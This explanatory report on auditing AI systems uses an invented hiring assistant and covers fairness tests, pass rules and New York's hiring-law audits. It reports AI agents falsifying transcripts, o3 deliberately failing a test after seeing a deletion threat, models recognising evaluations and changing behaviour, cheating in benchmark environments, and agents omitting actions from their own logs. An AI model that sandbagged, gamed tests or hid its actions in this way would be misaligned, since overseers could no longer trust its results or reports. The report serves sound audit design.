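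| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since an outsider received its hash | Whether the entry was true at the time, and whether the system recorded everything |

These methods give the auditor more confidence that a test result applies to the live system. This is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the assistant is fair or accurate. An attested model can still discriminate, and an unaltered log can contain a false entry.

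### Are the outputs and logs authentic and complete?

AI agents that can run commands may be able to alter the record of what they did. Agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined, but the investigators saw no successful change to the underlying record. Logs therefore need to come from a source that the agent cannot write to.

One safeguard in the hiring assistant's threat model is a log of every web search. If the assistant writes that log itself, a missing entry could mean that no search took place or that the assistant failed to record it. The employer's network equipment can keep a separate list of every outside connection, and the assistant should have no password for that equipment. Likewise, an auditor who receives a spreadsheet exported by the vendor's staff should compare some of its rows with the original database.

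An auditor can check whether records are complete by counting the same events in two places. If the employer's applicant database holds 4,000 applications for the audit period and the ranking log has 3,940 entries, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 60. Those applicants may have withdrawn, or the work-permit filter may have removed them before the ranking. The comparison misses removed cases only if someone has removed them from both records, which is less likely when different organisations hold the records.

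### Did the auditee tune the system to the audit?

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers call it "fairwashing" when a company similarly puts on an appearance of fairness for an auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) attributes the temptation to regulation and public image, which reward a company for appearing fair whether or not it is.

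A company can mislead an auditor by handing over a doctored sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could find the smallest change to its data that would lift the ratio between two groups' selection rates to 0.8, the level the four-fifths rule requires. The company then draws the auditor's sample from the altered data. A regulator who holds the full data can use statistical tests to check whether the sample could be random, but some doctored samples pass them.

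A small sample makes it easier for a vendor to hide a disparity by choosing which records to send. Suppose 500 men and 500 women applied, and the assistant selected 50% of the men and 35% of the women, a ratio of 0.70. The vendor sends the auditor records for 50 of each, including 24 selected men and 20 selected women. The ratio in the sample is 0.83, which passes the 0.8 threshold. This result wouldn't be statistically suspicious, because more than a quarter of random samples of this size would also reach 0.8. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample or, better, by calculating the ratio from all 1,000 records, but only if the full records are genuine.

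A company can also pass honestly and change the system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company could introduce while giving the same answers as before on every case the auditor checked. If *B* is the number of cases the auditor can check, the gap between the groups' selection rates can grow by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *s* is the size of the larger group and *N* is the number of people whose results the company would flip to create the largest gap.

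Suppose the assistant selects 100 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, so there is no gap. To favour men as much as possible, the vendor would select the 400 rejected men and reject the 100 selected women, which makes *N* = 500. If an auditor guessed this plan and used 200 checks on those people, the vendor could still change the other 300 decisions, enough for a gap of 300/500, or 60 percentage points. A random sample of 200 applicants would include only about 100 of those 500 people, and the gap could reach about 80 points.

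This is a worst case, because a real employer is unlikely to want to select 300 extra men solely to be unfair. It also assumes that the company can build a model that memorises any set of answers. When Verma and colleagues tried the attack with ordinary classifiers, the gaps were smaller than the theoretical maximum. Larger audits reduced them further but did not eliminate them.

The calculation assumes the auditor never returns. A second sample of live decisions, drawn on a date the vendor doesn't know, would immediately expose a gap of 60 points. The auditor can also use private expectations about how a sensible system would answer. Verma and colleagues report that in earlier studies such expectations helped under some conditions, but only if the company did not know them.

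### Did the model recognise the test?

A language model may notice that it is being tested, even if no one programmed it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can distort results if the model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities or acts more carefully than usual on a test of its behavior. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test given to OpenAI's o3 with a hidden note that high-scoring models would face deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set.

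O'Brien also cites test results from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. In tests by AISI, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who looked only for open remarks about being tested would badly underestimate how often the model could tell. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the company Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

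A test can become useless if the model notices that it is artificial. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which used extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked artificial, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real case (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved as agents in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests covered moments when an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference.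 Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate, and giving it a false purpose lowered that rate. An agent that treats the test as a measure of persistence, for instance, might continue despite a warning that it would otherwise obey.

A small experiment on a newer model suggests a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when peralice added an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is also more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding than it first appears, because the added line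 revealed roughly what the test measured as well as that it was a test. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw.

An auditor can respond by making tests look like real work. CVs from "Jane Test" of "1 Example Street" are obviously tests, so the auditor of the hiring assistant should use realistic ones, mix them in with real applications and compare the results with live decisions. However, some dangerous situations are too rare in real use to provide a comparison, and staging them realistically may be unsafe.

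A developer can also look for signs of test recognition inside the model and suppress them. *igor ivanov's shortform* quotes an Anthropic document describing an experiment in which this moderately increased one model's misbehaviour. This suggests that the ordinary test had understated the problem, though interfering with a model's internals may also have side effects. Outsiders usually can't use this method without the developer's help.

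An auditor can also search a model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but this may be becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents through their reasoning and actions are weakening. Finding no mention of a test is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one.

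### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

Several of these checks depend on what the auditee lets the auditor see. People usually argue about access to the model, but an auditor can also ask for more test cases or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied all three and measured how well a simulated auditor performed.

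The researchers' auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. At the lowest level of access, it received only the audited model's final output. At the next level, it also received the raw score or the word probabilities behind that output. The researchers then revealed the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the probe. They repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices.

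| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| The probe's task | Estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions | Detect when the developer returns the answer to a different input | Distinguish lies from honest replies |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
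| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, where the gap runs from 0 to 1, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A bigger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from deeper access makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see.

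To make the manipulated answers hard to spot, the simulated developer took each query, found a similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, and returned the answer to that input instead. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With access to only the final prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing, for a total of only about 0.69. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

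The lies came from an existing collection of transcripts. A reply counted as a lie if someone had instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

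The scores behind these averages varied by model. Given only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Scores also varied by kind of lie. With full access and the most training data, the probe's average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. On one of these, in which a model chose a different answer under pressure, the probe did no better than guessing for Llama and Mistral. More training data often made scores on the other kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to one kind of lie.

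Goyal and colleagues call two resources "fungible" when an auditor with less of one can do the job equally well by having more of the other. They plot this with contour lines, each joining the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. The auditor can trade one resource for the other where a line runs diagonally, but where it runs parallel to an axis, more of the resource on that axis makes no difference.

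An auditor who has been refused deep access can use these results to negotiate. An auditor measuring a fairness gap can ask for more queries and computing power instead and lose little. For an auditor looking for lies, more transcripts partly make up for the lack of access, and for Mistral they could make up for it fully. But no number of yes-or-no answers will help an auditor detect the manipulated answers in this experiment, so an auditor looking for such manipulation has to insist on more access or tell readers that the audit cannot rule it out.

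The exact exchange rates should not go into a contract. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the charts show the best of the 64 runs, a better result than a working auditor should expect. The researchers also knew the right answers, which an auditor normally doesn't have. A cleverer method might do better with the same resources. Still, the results are good evidence that a company and an auditor should agree on access for a particular question and discuss data and computing power at the same time.

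### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI companies. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | What it requires | What deception it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access, some confidential documents, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
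| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, the ability to remove safeguards, interviews across departments, repeats of some company tests | Hidden systems or training, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, training data and internal communications, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
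| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown weaknesses in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-2, the auditor must confirm that the audited model is the deployed one, partly by using statistical signatures. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that such methods would catch an accidental mix-up more reliably than deliberate cheating. This is consistent with AAL-2's assumption that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, so an AAL-2 report offers little reassurance to a reader who suspects fraud. Even AAL-3 rests on the assumptions that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

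In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat. It would be far too expensive for the hiring assistant, but its ideas can work on a small scale, for example in an unannounced sample of live decisions, which costs very little.

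### Secrecy and security objections to deep access

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A competitor could learn a lot from a leading model's internals, and a thief who copied the model could run it without its safeguards. Logs may contain customers' private conversations or, for the hiring assistant, applicants' medical histories. Each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Goyal and colleagues add that even ordinary API access can help outsiders copy a model's abilities, recover some of its training data or find ways around its safeguards.

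But refusing deep access can leave serious problems undiscovered. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's internals and training data found it, while a team limited to the API did not. Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without refusing access. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored computers, and only part of the team might see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. A secure test environment can let auditors run experiments without taking the model away. It should also prevent the company from watching the experiments, so that the company can't use what it sees to prepare for the next audit. Anthropic and AISI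 have tried such an arrangement using OpenMined's PySyft software, but only on small systems that were not in production.

The security objection is strongest against giving an auditor a copy of a leading model, which auditors rarely need. It is much weaker against a supervised test on the company's premises, and weaker still against a hash or a count of log entries. If a company still refuses, the auditor should limit the conclusion to what they could detect with the available evidence. For the hiring assistant, the auditor could ask for a signed hash of the live software, read-only access to the network log and the right to choose which decisions to examine. The vendor could agree to all three without revealing how its model works.

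## Pass rules: deciding in advance what result counts

Once the parties settle the scope, baseline, threat model and verification, the auditor can combine them into one claim that a test can support or contradict. The claim also needs a pass rule, set before anyone sees a result, that classifies every possible result as pass, fail or undecided.

For the hiring assistant, suppose the parties have added career gaps to the questions in the scope. The auditor might write:

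> In at most 2% of cases, release 4.2 of the hiring assistant, as the employer ran it from 2 March to 31 August 2026 to rank applicants for UK shop-floor jobs, drops an applicant from the first page of 20 because of a career gap due to illness.

| Part | What the parties write down before testing |
|---|---|
| Scope | The release, settings, jobs and dates above; the auditor tests applications that had no career gap and reached the first page |
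| Baseline and criterion | The Equality Act 2010. The auditor copies each CV, adds a gap for illness, and ranks the job once with each version. A pair fails if only the version with the gap misses the first page |
| Threat model | An ordinary failure, in which the model treats a gap as a sign of a weak applicant and nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking |
| Verification | Signed hashes from the whole period match the tested copy, and the auditor draws the applications at random from the employer's own database |
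| Pass rule | 500 pairs: pass with 4 failures or fewer, fail with 16 or more, undecided in between or if the hashes don't match |

The auditor builds the test pairs from CVs that reached the first page, because a CV that wasn't there can't fail by dropping off it. A few hundred pairs in which neither version reached the first page would make the assistant look fair however it treated career gaps.

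The numbers 4 and 16 come from the 2% limit. An assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would fail ten pairs out of 500 on average. It would fail four or fewer 2.8% of the time and 16 or more 4.7% of the time, so either result is good evidence about which side of the limit the assistant is on. Eight failures would leave the claim undecided even though 8 out of 500 is 1.6%, because an assistant exactly at the limit would fail eight or fewer about a third of the time.

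A strict rule can also keep a good product from passing. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test only 44% of the time, and most of the other results would be undecided. With 1,000 pairs and a maximum of 12 failures, its chance of passing rises to 79%. The vendor and the employer should see these figures before they agree on a budget.

### No failures in *n* tests

Auditors who look for rare failures often find none, but the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

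1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. Any failure rate above the bound would produce a run with no failures less than 5% of the time.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

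Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered the 3/*n* rule as a reminder to fellow surgeons who reported operations with no complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to AI. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still give none on a test of that size 59% of the time. Of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed, seven have enough prompts to bound the rate at 1%, but none has the roughly 3,000 needed to bound it at 0.1%.

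Whether a clean result counts as a pass depends on the tolerance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an experiment with no false signals from 20 components. The upper bound on the false-signal rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance the researchers had set beforehand, so the method passed. With a 10% tolerance, the same result would not have passed.

Once a failure appears, the auditor needs more tests to support the same claim, as *CORE-RL* (2026) explains for AI systems that learn by trial and error. For the 2% limit on career gaps, 149 pairs are enough if none fails, but the auditor needs 236 if one does. If the auditor starts with 149 and carries on to 236 only if there is a failure, an assistant exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and will do so about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The auditor can allow for this with stricter limits at each stage, but only by planning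 the stages in advance.

### Why the cases must come from the stated scope

These bounds apply only to the kind of case the auditor sampled. Suppose the assistant passes 300 tests using CVs without career gaps, while 6% of real applicants have a gap. The formula puts the failure rate below 1%. But if the assistant wrongly rejects everyone with a gap, the rate across all applicants could be nearly 7%, and another 3,000 tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

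Developers' usual tests may not resemble real use either. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be a fair sample of what attackers send.

The cases also have to be independent. If the auditor writes 300 CVs from 30 templates, ten from each, an assistant that handles one CV well will probably handle the others from its template well too. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

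1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of tests per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 tests are worth about 158, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

The unit of counting can cause similar trouble. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged worse than a refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, the rate that matters to a user who receives one response.

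When testers adapt each attack to the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single test. If an expert tries 100 versions of a hidden instruction and none works, the hiring assistant has passed one test, not 100. Testers should also try the same methods on a system known to have the weakness. If the methods fail there too, their failure against the hiring assistant is not evidence that it is secure.

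### Choosing the measure afterwards

Suppose the assistant treats everyone alike, and the auditor compares 20 different pairs of groups using tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* makes the same point about a comparison of 20 genes, one of which will appear significant by chance on average. The US drug regulator, the FDA, explains the problem with a weather forecast: a 10% chance of rain on each of two days makes the chance of rain on at least one of them nearly 20%.

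A vendor can exploit the same arithmetic. If a biased assistant has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, a vendor who runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. The vendor can also hide failures without publishing anything false, for example by reporting a good result on gender and omitting a bad one on career gaps.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm just under 5% but makes real problems harder to detect. If the assistant must pass every test, the auditor doesn't need a correction to prevent a lucky pass, because one lucky result isn't enough. But a fair assistant would be more likely to fail a test by chance, so the parties should plan larger samples.

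An average can also hide failures. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes rules for spotting AI agents that have more permissions than they need. The rules scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, but their scores on data from six sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A trivial method that flagged every agent scored 0.601 overall and did better than the rules on two sources. A pass rule should therefore name the groups or sources that must pass separately, and a simple method that the system must beat.

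Medical researchers have more experience of this problem. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed, including the ordinary care that patients in both arms received, so registration may explain only part of the drop. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* provides more direct evidence, finding that trials whose main outcome had changed after registration were more likely to report a significant result.

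### Registering the rule

An auditor registers a test by making a dated record of the claim, the method and the pass rule before the results exist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends making this record public and including any departures from the plan that the parties will allow.

AI researchers have recorded their pass rules in advance in several ways. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used a public registry, the Open Science Framework, and listed its departures from the plan. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) fixed its rules in a file and recorded the file's hash. When no method met its strictest standard, the researchers reported that as the finding rather than relax the standard. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) recorded its rules in the project's version history, and one of its verdicts was "cannot be settled at this budget". It also reports how long before the runs the researchers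 recorded each rule. For one comparison the gap was only two minutes, which is still early enough if nobody had seen any results.

A private hash is weak evidence, since a vendor could write ten different protocols, hash them all and reveal whichever one gave the best result. Sending the hash to the employer or a registry before testing prevents this, but the vendor could still run the whole test several times and report only the last run. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, closes this gap by giving each project a fixed allowance for error. Every audit that begins uses up part of it, even if nobody finishes the audit.

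### Undecidable claims and missing records

A claim can remain undecided because a record is missing, however many tests the auditor runs. Zhao's paper, published in October 2026, covers claims that companies make about AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email". It adapts the preconditions in the assurance standard ISAE 3000, and counts a claim as auditable only if someone has specified four things before the check:

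- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule

If the claim is that every action met the policy, one proven violation makes it "contradicted". It is "supported" only if the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

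In the paper's invented case, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The more precise version of the claim about approval is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. The agent keeps a log of what it sends, an authorization server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

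| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step, but there are no records of emails | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent did |
| All three records agree about one email | That email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match all the others |
| The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval | The claim is contradicted |
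| The server has lost its log for the hour when the agent sent an email | That email is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | The fourth email is undecidable, because someone else may have used the account |

The confirmation in the chat window is poor evidence that a person approved that recipient and attachment, because the agent's own software generated it. The firm could easily mistake it for an approval.

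Zhao adds three conditions for agents, because an agent often writes the only record of its own actions. Someone else must keep a record that would reveal any action the agent left out. An approval must cover the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient. The auditor must check that a log is complete as well as unaltered, since a signature protects only the entries already in the log.

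The proof that these conditions are necessary compares two versions of March with identical records. In the first, every email complied. In the second, the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. An auditor who sees only that log must give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. Hash chains detected none, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

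This method suits a claim about every case, such as "a named recruiter reviews every application that the assistant ranks below the first page". The career-gap claim allows some failures, so the auditor has to combine the method with the statistical rule. A cautious auditor can count all the pairs with missing records first as passes and then as failures. If 1 of the 500 pairs fails and 2 lack records, there are between 1 and 3 failures, and the assistant passes either way. If 10 pairs lack records instead, there could be as many as 11 failures, and the claim stays undecided.

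The paper reports no test of its method, and the records in its worked case did not come from running an agent. The method also does not cover sampling, auditor independence or how large an error must be to matter. A proper test would involve planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. The logical argument for independent records is sound without such a test, but nobody yet knows whether auditors who use the worksheet would make fewer mistakes or how long the worksheet would take them.

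### Audit cards

Readers can't judge a verdict without knowing how the auditor reached it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard record with six headings:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they evaluated it
- what access and resources they had
- how the company chose and paid them, including any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can raise corrections

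Throughout the card, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. For the hiring assistant, the card would record that the vendor paid for the audit, that the auditor could draw applications from the employer's database, and that a new release would make the result obsolete.

Staufer and colleagues used these headings to review 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how thoroughly it covered each heading and principle, and the average score was 0.86.

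| Information | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|
| Any of the auditors' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| The auditors' access and resources | 7 of 20 |
| The auditors' background | 3 of 20 |
| How the auditors were chosen, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 of 20 |
| What would make the result obsolete | 0 of 20 |

Only three reports covered selection or contracts, and they mostly described people hired to provide a human comparison, not the auditors. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies and found only two that required or recommended that auditors disclose their access and resources.

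The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, and companies may have improved since early 2025. A card can also contain false information, and filling one in takes time that a small team may not have. The checklist covers how to interpret the scores but not when the threshold was set, so a vendor could choose its 2% limit after seeing the results and still answer every question truthfully. Auditors should add the registration date and the original pass rule.

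### Teaching to the test

One objection is that a company that knows the rule will build its product to satisfy it. If the vendor changes the assistant so that it ignores career gaps, applicants benefit even if the vendor only wanted to pass. But the vendor could also lengthen the first page from 20 names to 200, so that hardly anyone drops off it, while recruiters still read only the first 20. The claim above states the length of the page for this reason.

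The parties can publish the rule without publishing the test cases. The vendor can know that the auditor will add career gaps to 500 CVs, but it shouldn't know which CVs or how the auditor will word the gaps. Kaur suggests that independent bodies control access to such cases. In the protocol from *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, the evaluator also withholds the final scores until the company has committed to the version it wants judged, so the company can't use the scores to choose a version.

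Secret cases don't stay useful forever. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, used cases its researchers had already examined only to diagnose problems. Once they had revealed the formal test set, they could not tune a later version on it and then present the same set as independent confirmation. An auditor who returns every year therefore needs new cases each time. Outsiders also can't check the quality of cases that are kept secret, so the auditor should publish them after retiring them.

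New cases won't help if the rule doesn't cover a harm, so the auditor should keep part of the budget for open-ended tests with no pass mark. Suppose a recruiter notices during these tests that the assistant ranks part-time workers low. The auditor should report this alongside the career-gap verdict, leaving that verdict unchanged, then write a criterion for part-time work and test it on fresh CVs. The original CVs can't confirm the problem, because a recruiter who looks at enough CVs will find some pattern by chance.

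## Audits that lacked these conditions and what followed

Companies and governments began publishing AI audits well before auditors agreed on what to settle first. New York City's hiring law is the best-documented case because two groups of researchers and a state auditor have checked its results.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 required employers to publish certain figures about their hiring software, whatever those figures were. When the law took effect in July 2023, some news outlets wrongly reported that it made companies prove the software was free from racial and gender bias.

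The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it does any of these. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly say the law does not cover them if human managers keep the main role in decisions. The invented hiring assistant would need an audit at a company that interviews everyone on the first page of the ranking, but not at one whose recruiters give the ranking no more weight than an interview.

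For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both.

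The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might consider itself exempt, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about shops and warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers send only to applicants.

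### What the New York audits measured

The required measure is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For a tool that scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the men's rate, but the published audit does not show this disparity.

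The law also leaves out age and disability, so an auditor could follow it exactly and never look at career gaps due to illness.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The law created no central collection, and finding the audits took hundreds of hours.

| What they found | Share of the 116 audits |
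|---|---|
| No identifiable date on which the employer began using the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the law's own definition rules out | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8, the level in the four-fifths rule | 53% |

The ratios above 1 arose mostly because auditors interpreted the one-sentence formula differently and disagreed about which group to compare the others with.

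Verification was even weaker. The city's rules let auditors use "test data" if an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are about the same for every group, so auditing with them would make almost any tool look fair, even a badly biased one. Other auditors pooled real records from several employers, which the rules also allow. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of HireVue's software that appeared to share the same underlying results. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer named on the report.

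Missing information about applicants can also change the result. Suppose an employer selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants did not give their sex. If all 200 were women and none was selected, the women's rate would fall to 225/700 and the ratio to 0.64; if all of them were selected, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

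*Null Compliance*, the earlier study, found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, which looks much better than the 53% in the table. The results are closer than they seem because the 53% counts audits, not ratios, and the nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine of the earlier study's 13 distinct reports. Both samples also include only audits that somebody chose to publish. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but its reason is not public.

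Some companies nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

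### Two years of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". DCWP depended on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to file complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

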